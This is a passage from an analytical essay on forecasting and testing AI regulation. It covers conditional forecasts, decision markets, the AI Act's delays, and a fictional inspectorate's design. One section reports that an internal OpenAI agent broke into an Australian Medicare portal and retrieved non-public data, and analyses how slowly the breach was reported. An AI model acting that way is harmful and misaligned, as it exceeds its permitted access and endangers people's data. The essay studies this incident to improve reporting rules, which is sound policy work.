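| On 1 January 2029, will permanent staff fill at least 32 of the 40 posts? | The national audit office, from payroll records | Does a lawyer on loan from a ministry count? |
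| By 30 June 2029, will inspectors find at least five of ten violations that auditors have hidden in a volunteer developer's files? | The auditors | Do the inspectors know that it is a test? |
| For at least half of the serious incidents reported in 2029, will inspectors decide within seven days whether to order action? | The audit office, from dated case files | Is a request for more information a decision? |
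| One year after the next election, will the inspectorate still have its licensing power and at least 90 percent of its budget, after inflation? | The published law and budget | What if parliament merges it with another agency? |

If parliament never creates the inspectorate, the organisers would cancel all four, which makes these conditional forecasts.

Forecasters will probably do best on staffing and political survival, because they can look up how other new agencies fared. The questions about hidden violations and response times depend more on AI progress. Forecasters who expect too little progress will expect too few incidents, and so will be too optimistic about how quickly 40 people can handle them. Asking them to predict the number of reports as well would show whether this caused a bad forecast.

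Suppose the pooled forecasts are 70 percent for staffing, 30 for the hidden violations, 40 for speed and 80 for survival. If the answers turn out to be yes, no, no and yes, the average Brier score is 0.095, much better than the 0.25 that results from forecasting 50 percent every time. Four answers about one agency could still be luck, so the organisers should ask similar questions about other new regulators. The drafters can use the forecasts before the answers are known. Given a 70 percent chance of filling the posts and a 30 percent chance of finding the violations, they might spend the next million dollars on better tools for inspectors before hiring more inspectors.

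## Can conditional forecasts compare two designs?

The four tournament questions assume a fixed design for the inspectorate, but its drafters also have to choose between designs. The obvious way to compare two designs is to ask forecasters how likely a serious AI incident is by 2030 if parliament adopts design A, if it adopts design B, and if it adopts neither. If the answers were 8, 11 and 14 percent, design A would look like the best choice.

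A betting market can produce the same three numbers. A trader might pay 8 cents for a contract on an incident under design A. If parliament adopts A, the contract pays $1 if an incident occurs and nothing otherwise. If parliament doesn't adopt A, the trader gets the 8 cents back. Robin Hanson invented futarchy, a form of government that makes decisions with such markets, according to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*.

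Even a perfect conditional probability may not be the number the drafters need. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out that the chance of an outcome after observing an event can differ from its chance after causing that event. For the inspectorate, the difference can be large enough to reverse the ranking of the options.

### How a helpful inspectorate can look harmful

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 are dangerous because AI is advancing fast and developers are careless. Parliament creates the inspectorate in 80 percent of the dangerous worlds, where people are alarmed, but in only 10 percent of the safe ones. The inspectorate cuts the chance of a serious incident from 50 to 30 percent in a dangerous world and from 5 to 3 percent in a safe one.

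| | Worlds with the inspectorate | Incidents there | Worlds without it | Incidents there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 160 | 48 | 40 | 20 |
| Safe | 80 | 2.4 | 720 | 36 |
| Total | 240 | 50.4 | 760 | 56 |

Incidents occur in 21 percent of the worlds with the inspectorate and in about 7 percent of those without it. An accurate forecaster who knew all this would therefore say an incident is almost three times as likely if parliament creates the inspectorate as if it doesn't. Yet the inspectorate helps in every world. If all 1,000 parliaments created it, 84 worlds would have an incident, and if none did, 140 would. The drafters need to compare 8.4 percent with 14 percent, and neither number appears in the forecaster's answer.

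The same problem can make the better of two designs look worse. Suppose design A is this inspectorate, which prevents 40 percent of incidents, and design B is a weaker one that prevents 20 percent. Of the 240 parliaments that act, 160 choose A, 140 of them in dangerous worlds. The other 80 choose B, only 20 of them in dangerous worlds. Incidents then occur in about 27 percent of the worlds with A and 13 percent of those with B.

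The error can also make a design look better than it is. If mostly well-governed countries with careful developers create inspectorates, even a useless inspectorate will seem to prevent incidents. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* compares conditional markets to observational studies, where it is also hard to separate the effect of a treatment from the effects of the reasons people received it.

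### Asking for the effect itself

One remedy is to tell forecasters to ignore why a policy was adopted and estimate only what it would change. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for six American policies, including retraining for displaced workers and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month. They asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how each policy by itself would affect economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force.

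The median economist expected the basic income to leave growth in 2030 unchanged and to lower labour force participation by two percentage points. Many respondents also thought that rapid AI progress would make such policies more likely to pass. An ordinary conditional forecast could therefore have included job losses caused by AI in the estimated effect of the basic income. The instruction to ignore the politics avoids this if forecasters can follow it, but nobody can check whether they did.

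Organisers can also fix the background conditions. In the example with 1,000 worlds, they would ask about dangerous and safe worlds separately. For dangerous worlds, forecasters would answer 30 percent with the inspectorate and 50 percent without it. For safe worlds, they would answer 3 percent with it and 5 percent without it. Since 20 percent of the worlds are dangerous and 80 percent are safe, weighting the answers by these shares gives the correct figures of 8.4 percent with the inspectorate and 14 percent without it.

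Karger and colleagues asked economists for each policy's effect both in general and under rapid AI progress. The median estimate of retraining's effect on annual growth was 0.1 percentage points in general and 0.2 under rapid progress. But specifying the pace of AI progress doesn't remove most of the disagreement, because economists' forecasts for the economy differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to it, and less over how fast AI would progress.

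Choosing which conditions to fix is also hard. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to search for important ones. In interviews, they asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of that chance. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms.

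These scores don't measure what a policy would achieve, though. A question about restricting computing power got only 0.13 percent of the maximum score. One possible reason is that restrictions reduce the danger but their adoption suggests the danger is high, so hearing about them would hardly change anyone's estimate of it. Treating the low score as a measure of the policy's effect would repeat the mistake about the inspectorate.

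Forecasters could instead estimate the probability of an incident if the inspectorate's bill passes by one vote and if it fails by one vote. Luck would largely decide such a close vote, so the two worlds should be about equally dangerous apart from the bill's effects. But most votes aren't that close, so the organisers would usually have to cancel both questions.

### The branch not taken

Even with a well-worded question, only the forecast for the option that is chosen can be scored. Suppose two forecasters both give an 8 percent chance of an incident if parliament creates the inspectorate. If parliament doesn't create it, one says the chance is 40 percent and the other says 8. Parliament creates it and no incident follows. Both get the same excellent Brier score of 0.0064, although one thinks the inspectorate prevents most incidents and the other thinks it has no effect.

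If money is at stake, this gap also gives traders a reason to manipulate the market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises a result by Othman and Sandholm, who showed that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no interest in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

For example, suppose a minister has promised to adopt whichever design has the lower market estimate of the risk of an incident. The estimates are 20 percent for design A and 30 percent for design B. A trader knows that the true risks are 20 and 25 percent. If the trader corrects only B's price, the minister still adopts A, the organisers refund all bets on B, and the trader earns nothing. So the trader also buys contracts on A until its price reaches 26 percent. The minister now adopts B, the worse design, and the trader gets a refund on the A contracts and can expect a profit on B.

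Decision markets can prevent this by sometimes choosing at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the standard construction. Each option has its own conditional market, and a rule turns the final forecasts into a probability of choosing each option. The rule can strongly favour the best-looking option, but it must give every option some chance. If the minister has a 5 percent chance of adopting B, the organisers can multiply the payouts on B by 20 if it is adopted. Traders then have as much reason to be honest about B as if its market were certain to be settled. Choosing at random also removes the confounding, because the draw does not depend on how dangerous the world is.

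The drawback is that a government must sometimes adopt an option it expects to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. In the minister's case, a 5 percent chance of choosing B adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the expected risk. But if the lottery picks B and people die, the minister will have to explain to their families why the government adopted a design it expected to be worse.

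A lottery is easier to defend for small choices. The drafters might have 20 undecided details, such as whether a first notice should be one page or three. They could open markets on all 20, then pick one detail at random and settle it with a coin flip. They would cancel the other 19 markets and decide those details normally. Traders wouldn't know which market would count, so they would have a reason to be accurate in all of them.

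*Proxy Forecasting* avoids the lottery by using forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's consequences. For example, forecasters could predict how often inspectors in a game learn enough in time, with and without the 72-hour rule. The organisers would run both versions of the game and score both forecasts, so the minister could always choose the option that looks better. But the scores would not show whether behaviour in the games resembles that of real developers.

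### Early forecasts of AI policies

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop to find the policies that would most reduce AI risk. About 20 forecasters and experts worked with four scenarios for 2030, identified events that could lead to each, and forecast how policies would affect those events.

In one result, the median forecast of the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51 or 68 percent, depending on whether policies on computer hardware were in place. This difference is weak evidence because only five or six people answered each question on average, so one different participant could have moved the median noticeably. The number of actors is also only loosely related to harm, and governments may be most likely to control hardware when many actors are already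 competing.

Metaculus warned readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative. The background assumptions also soon became outdated. A story written to illustrate one scenario had OpenAI developing GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was about right, but it put China at least five years behind, which was far too long. An estimate of how hardware controls would work in that world would be of little use to an inspectorate today.

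In a larger 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about how AI might change the risk of a man-made epidemic. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, either deliberately or by accident.

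The median expert gave 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems by early 2026. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

A world in which AI passes the test years early is probably one where AI is advancing quickly in many other ways. The experts may have included those other advances in their answers, so the fivefold increase doesn't isolate the effect of this one ability.

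The questions about safeguards were closer to a comparison of policies, because they held AI's abilities fixed. Experts first assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, which raised the median risk estimate to 1.25 percent. They then also assumed that AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

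This gives the inspectorate a reason to consider rules for DNA suppliers as well as AI developers. However, it is only a judgement, and such epidemics are so rare that the outcome will provide little evidence of whether it is correct.

### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

A government could also use conditional forecasts to decide when to act. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, June 2026) proposes giving several AI forecasting systems read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the laboratory carried on as planned. Development would pause if an estimate was high enough, and could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

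Abaluck, an economist who also worked on Karger and colleagues' survey, sees this as a way to act before a model has shown a dangerous ability. The inspectorate's licensing threshold also applies early, but it is based only on computing power.

The questions have to be very specific. In one of Abaluck's examples, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to general customers before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is a biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere by 1 June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial contributing factor. This wording also stops the systems from giving a low estimate merely because they predict that the government will step in.

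The trigger makes false alarms impossible to confirm. If the systems estimate a 12 percent chance of disaster and inspectors halt the release, the condition is never met, so nobody learns whether 12 percent was too high. Only estimates below the trigger can be scored. Abaluck would therefore test the systems on more frequent events, such as release dates, test scores and small security incidents. Accurate forecasts of these events would be encouraging, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship with views on long-term risks.

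Even rare errors would matter to a small inspectorate. If it received one estimate a month for each of ten developers, and each estimate had a 1 percent chance of wrongly crossing the trigger, it would order more than one mistaken pause a year on average. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide information from the systems. Abaluck suggests audits, heavy fines and criminal liability for concealment, so the inspectorate would still need people who can find hidden violations.

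Abaluck says that a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action, but he otherwise leaves the trigger level open. He also accepts that forecasts of how each regulation would change the risk are more relevant to decisions. An inspectorate could learn from his dashboard that something has to be done, but the drafters could not use it to choose between design A and design B.

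### Forecasts of experiments

The best evidence on whether people can predict a policy's effect comes from randomised experiments. Researchers give one group a treatment and another group nothing or a different treatment, so they observe outcomes under both conditions. They can ask for forecasts beforehand and score the predicted difference against the observed one.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and others to forecast how 15 incentives and psychological techniques would affect people's effort on a task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96 percent of individual forecasts. Experts predicted the size of the effects more accurately than non-experts but were no better at ranking the treatments, so hiring experts to rank designs may not produce a better ranking.

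*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) examined experts' forecasts of the results of different versions of a key-pressing task. The experts had seen the results of three versions before they made their forecasts, and a straight line drawn between those three results predicted the others at least as well as they did. The paper also examined forecasts for 53 ways of encouraging people to exercise and 22 text messages about flu vaccines. For these, behavioural scientists did no better than a model that assumed nothing would work.

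*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast overestimated effects but still predicted quite well which would be larger. Experts in a project's field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

Forecasters can severely overestimate effects. In a trial in Pakistan, provincial politicians sent recorded phone messages to voters and sometimes asked them a question. The calls had no detectable effect on what voters thought of their politicians or the government. For *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (2023), Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues asked 280 academics and policy staff to predict the results, and the average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects. When told that a pilot had also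 found no effect, people who didn't claim expertise in the subject lowered their forecasts, but self-declared experts were much more reluctant to do so.

Practical experience may help more. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) studied trials by two "nudge units", government teams that test small changes such as rewording a letter. Most forecasters overestimated the effects, but people who worked on nudges were almost perfectly calibrated. This is a reason to ask people who have run inspections, as well as people who study them, for forecasts about the inspectorate.

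One experiment tested a belief behind the biorisk forecasts. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median forecasts for the percentage of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

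| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30 | 40 |
| Superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| All forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double beginners' success rate in the laboratory, but it made no statistically significant difference. Experts had made the opposite mistake about a written test, on which AI matched virologists sooner than they expected. A rule triggered by test scores could therefore take effect long before the danger it was meant to address. The experiment used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much today's much stronger models would help.

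The same 77 people put the chance of a major man-made outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent, even though AI had already passed the virology test. The earlier experts had forecast 1.5 percent if AI passed that test. The forecasts came from different groups and used slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so they don't clearly contradict each other, but they do suggest that people may revise their estimates less after an event than a conditional forecast implies.

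AI systems now predict the results of experiments fairly well. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the results of economic studies from their published plans. Nearly all the studies were randomised, and their results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on an exam with a standard deviation of 100 points. The median error was 0.082 when the prediction was simply the average effect found in the other papers. Astra's average squared error was about half that of always predicting no effect, and it exaggerated effects only mildly.

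These experiments mostly test limited changes on many people. No one can randomly assign inspectorates to 1,000 similar countries, and ten developers are too few for most experiments. Developers may also look for ways around a rule, while people who receive a text message about a vaccine have no reason to. The record is a better guide to single procedures, such as how inspectors word a request for information, than to a whole inspectorate.

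The drafters can still use it to correct their expectations. Suppose experts predict that inspectors in the game testing the 72-hour rule will learn enough in time in 70 percent of cases with the rule, up from 40 percent without it. If the true effect is half as large, the figure with the rule is 55 percent, and the drafters need about 173 games of each version instead of 42. They could collect forecasts from several groups before play, score them against the results of both versions, and give the most accurate group more weight when asking how the rule would affect real developers.

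## How did early tests of AI rules and bodies hold up?

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from wars, pandemics, markets and tax law. The first AI laws and agencies now allow a small backtest on AI governance itself, because people studied some of them in draft and part of the outcome is already clear.

### The AI Act from draft to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and put most of its duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or marking exams. Open Loop ran its trial with 53 companies in June and July 2022. ChatGPT came out that November and didn't fit the draft well, because a general-purpose model has no single use. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on the final version that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August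 2024.

The EU began changing the AI Act before most of it applied. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published a package of amendments on 19 November 2025, and the part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament had approved that part in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the high-risk duties start 16 months late, in December 2027, for a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, and 12 months late, in August 2028, for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

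The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment did not defer the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models, which the AI Office has enforced since August 2026. The EU also added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, this ban applies from December 2026.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time.

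The delay also limits the backtest. The companies in the 2022 trial mainly judged the high-risk duties, which will first apply almost five and a half years after the trial. Most of the companies expected that they could comply, but nobody can yet check whether they were right.

### Which problems did people see coming?

The table compares six problems with the AI Act with what people had said about them beforehand.

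| Problem | Who named it early | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data had to be complete and free of errors | Companies in the 2022 trial | The final text asks for this only "to the best extent possible" |
| The line between a system's provider and its user was unclear | Companies in the 2022 trial | The line remains, and a red team later showed how to exploit it |
| Regulators would have too few qualified staff | The trial's organisers | The AI Office is asking for 38 more people |
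| The draft didn't fit general-purpose models | Some of the negotiators | Legislators added new duties after ChatGPT |
| Technical standards would be late | None of the tests | The EU postponed the high-risk duties |
| Political support would weaken | None of the tests | The EU postponed the high-risk duties |

The trial was most successful at testing the wording of particular duties. It was only partly responsible for the change to the data rule, because the companies were endorsing wording that Parliament had already proposed. The warning about staffing was sound, but it was based on the organisers' opinion rather than the results of the companies' tasks.

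Late standards were a more serious omission. The Act states many duties in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into technical instructions for companies. The Commission asked for these standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but they weren't ready. It gave this as one of its main reasons for proposing a delay. Parliament's stated aim was to prevent legal uncertainty.

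The trial could hardly have revealed this problem, because companies answered questions about whether they could follow the text, not whether the standards would arrive on time. Scenario scrutiny might have revealed it, since anyone describing a company's first day under the Act would have had to name the standard the company was using. Organizers of a forecasting tournament could also have asked whether the standards would be out by April 2025, and forecasters could have looked up how long earlier standards took.

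General-purpose models were also partly foreseeable. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and in November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the talks among EU governments, put a clause on general-purpose AI into a draft. But the trial's five subjects did not include such models. The participating companies raised a closely related problem when they pointed out that they built their products from other firms' AI.

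The trial could not test political support. Neither could the German building-code trial, whose bill lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed. Each trial would have needed a separate forecast of political support.

People in the trial named three of the six problems. This isn't a success rate, because I chose the six knowing how things had turned out, and nobody has counted how many early warnings about the Act proved wrong.

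### Institutes that kept their staff and changed their purpose

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, mainly to test advanced models. Neither institute could force a company to cooperate. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

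The American change was fairly easy to foresee. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, which had given the institute much of its work, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. A forecaster could have seen a substantial chance of a new mission from the platform and the election polls alone. The British change was harder to predict because it came seven months after an election, from a government that had campaigned for binding AI rules. Three days before it, the American vice president, JD Vance, gave a speech at a summit in Paris criticising the focus on safety. If his speech influenced the British decision, the two institutes are not independent cases.

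The answer to "Will the institute still exist in two years?" would have been yes for both institutes, but it would not have shown whether they still did the same work. The tournament question has a similar gap because it covers only whether the inspectorate keeps its licensing power and budget. A better version would list the inspectorate's main tasks, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and ask an auditor which of them it still performs.

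### Sandboxes test the product

The AI Act also requires each EU country to set up a regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops or tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. The company and the regulator agree on a plan, and the regulator explains what the law requires. If the company follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the regulator can't fine it for breaking the Act, but the company is still liable for any damage.

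A trial application tests whether a rule makes sense, and its participants can recommend deleting a clause, whereas a sandbox mainly shows whether a product can meet the rule. Sandboxes can also inform the rules, since regulators must report each year on what they have learned in them and can suggest changes to the Act. But companies in a sandbox have volunteered, know that the regulator is watching, and face no fines if they cooperate, so their behaviour is little guide to how other companies will act.

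If the inspectorate puts a hospital assistant in a sandbox for six months, it may learn that the assistant's logs are too short to reconstruct an incident. It can then require longer logs, but it still won't know whether a developer would hide an incident to avoid a $500 million fine.

### The Medicare breach and the 72-hour rule

The OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government portal resembles the invented hospital incident in the game about the inspectorate's reporting rule. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it hacked into a Services Australia portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later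 said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

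The table shows what the inspectorate's rule would have changed, if the 72 hours had started when OpenAI recorded the incident.

| Stage | Actual days | Days with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 54 | 54 |
| From that record to the email | 29 | 3 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 92 | 66 |

The 72-hour rule would have saved 26 days, but more than half of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded anything to report. A duty to check the logs of agents with internet access within 14 days could have saved more. With both rules, the government would have received the report within 17 days of the breach. However, a company with billions of runs would need software to do most of the checking.

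Even the 26 days depend on the wording. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The word "determining" allows this kind of delay even without bad intent, and a short first notice would close the loophole.

The breach might also fall outside the definition of an incident. California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this breach probably fits none of the law's other categories. If so, a 72-hour deadline for such incidents would have made no difference.

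The case also exposes a flaw in the game about the rule. The game begins with an engineer finding signs of the incident on the first day, and it gives inspectors seven days. In the real case, OpenAI found the breach long after seven days had passed, so the inspectors would have failed with or without the rule. The drafters should add games in which nobody at the company notices the incident for weeks.

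Australia's government commissioned a review of the incident. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed and tested its procedures well for malicious cyberattacks, but not for a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they were slow to consider its wider implications. British planners had a similar problem with Covid-19.

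A one-day exercise could have found the inbox problem by sending a message about a fictional breach and timing how long it took to reach someone who could act. The inspectorate's law could also name a reporting address that staff watch day and night.

Some people had seen the need for a reporting duty in advance. On 18 September, cmwlsn (2026) wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that the government's proposed AI standards might require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents, and that experts had long asked for safety rules for the most advanced models. The prime minister's office heard of the breach only at about that time, so the proposal was probably not a response to it.

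The government has since promised a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). "Rapidly" needs to be defined by a specific deadline, or a company could argue that 29 days was rapid for such a large investigation. The government has also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but, as with Exercise Cygnus, a better measure will be how many it has completed in two years.

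### How long does a test stay valid?

A test of an AI rule can go out of date before the rule applies. The 2022 trial of the AI Act took place about 65 months before the Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length would grow about 600-fold between the trial and the start of the duties.

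METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment drew on internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

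The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

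Suppose the inspectorate's drafters finish their games on 1 January 2027 and the inspectorate opens a year later. They assume the results remain useful until AI has advanced as much as it would have in 18 months at the earlier pace. The table shows when the results stop being useful.

| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Months of earlier progress in 2027 | When the results expire |
|---|---|---|
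| 1.1 times | 13 | May 2028 |
| 1.4 times | 17 | Late January 2028 |
| 1.9 times | 23 | October 2027 |
| 2.9 times | 35 | July 2027 |

The test results expire before the inspectorate opens under METR's main estimate, and only a few weeks after it opens under the estimate for all developers. The second estimate may better suit an inspectorate with ten developers, but the drafters can't settle which is right, so they should plan to test again in the second half of 2027.

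The 18-month figure is a guess, and some findings will last longer than others. If inspectors can catch 40 percent of the violations hidden in a company's files, that rate could change with the next model, which may hide violations better or help inspectors find them. The finding that a developer can avoid the threshold by splitting a training run will hold until someone changes the rule's text. An inbox that staff check once a day will be too slow no matter how good AI becomes.

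In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a reason to expect some tests to last longer than the table suggests. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those improvements. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it may overstate how fast the inspectorate's real surroundings will change.

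The history of the AI Act partly supports their view. GPT-3 existed before the Commission's proposal, but legislators rewrote the Act only after ChatGPT had brought similar technology to millions of people. In Australia, 38 of the 92 days of delay came after OpenAI had recorded the breach, while people at the company and in government were investigating, writing messages and forwarding them.

But a test can become outdated even if institutions change slowly, because AI capabilities can advance quickly. If developers run ten times as many agents in 2028 as in 2027, and each agent causes incidents as often as before, the 15 inspectors who handle reports will face ten times as many incidents. The inspectors may work exactly as they did in the test and still fall far behind. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is a good reason to trust an old test of how officials make decisions, but not one of their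 workload.

### Keeping a test up to date

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test, which the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed to do with its stress test. Repeating all 84 games about the 72-hour rule every nine months would be expensive, but the drafters could repeat only the parts that AI progress is likely to change, such as the search for hidden violations, and spend the money on doing those well. Before December 2027, the EU could also ask companies to apply the final high-risk duties to their current products, using whatever standards exist by then.

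Another remedy is to test how quickly a government can correct its rules. The AI Act's amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, which is fast for an EU law. Yet it took effect only six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, so until late July companies couldn't be certain that the deadline would be postponed in time. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, AI would advance as much in 250 days as it previously did in almost 16 months.

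Some parts of the Act are easier to change. The Commission can alter the computing threshold for general-purpose models by itself, unless Parliament or the governments object within three months. The inspectorate's drafters could test a similar power in a tabletop exercise. They would tell the players that a model just below the licensing threshold has helped criminals break into a bank, then ask who proposes a lower threshold, who must agree, and when it binds the developer. If that date is more than a few months away, the law needs an emergency procedure.

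The law could also replace some fixed dates and computing thresholds with triggers based on measured capability. For example, a developer might need a licence once its model completes half of a set of difficult hacking tasks without help. If AI advanced faster than expected, the licence requirement would begin sooner, without a new vote. Lawmakers would also rely less on forecasts of when AI will reach an ability, which in the biorisk study predicted dates that were years too late.

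Such triggers cause disputes about measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So two well-informed groups with access to internal data could disagree about whether a trigger had been met. A rule that applied "when progress doubles" would be even more open to dispute, since METR's estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

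Companies also need time to prepare. The Commission first proposed starting the AI Act's high-risk duties once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they weren't. Parliament and EU governments chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply whether or not the standards are ready.

The inspectorate could combine these approaches by requiring a licence for any model above either the computing threshold or a set score on a named test. The law would have to specify who runs the test, how often, and how much help the model gets. The testers should also have the legal right to see the developer's unredacted internal results, and a legal duty to replace the test when most new models pass it.
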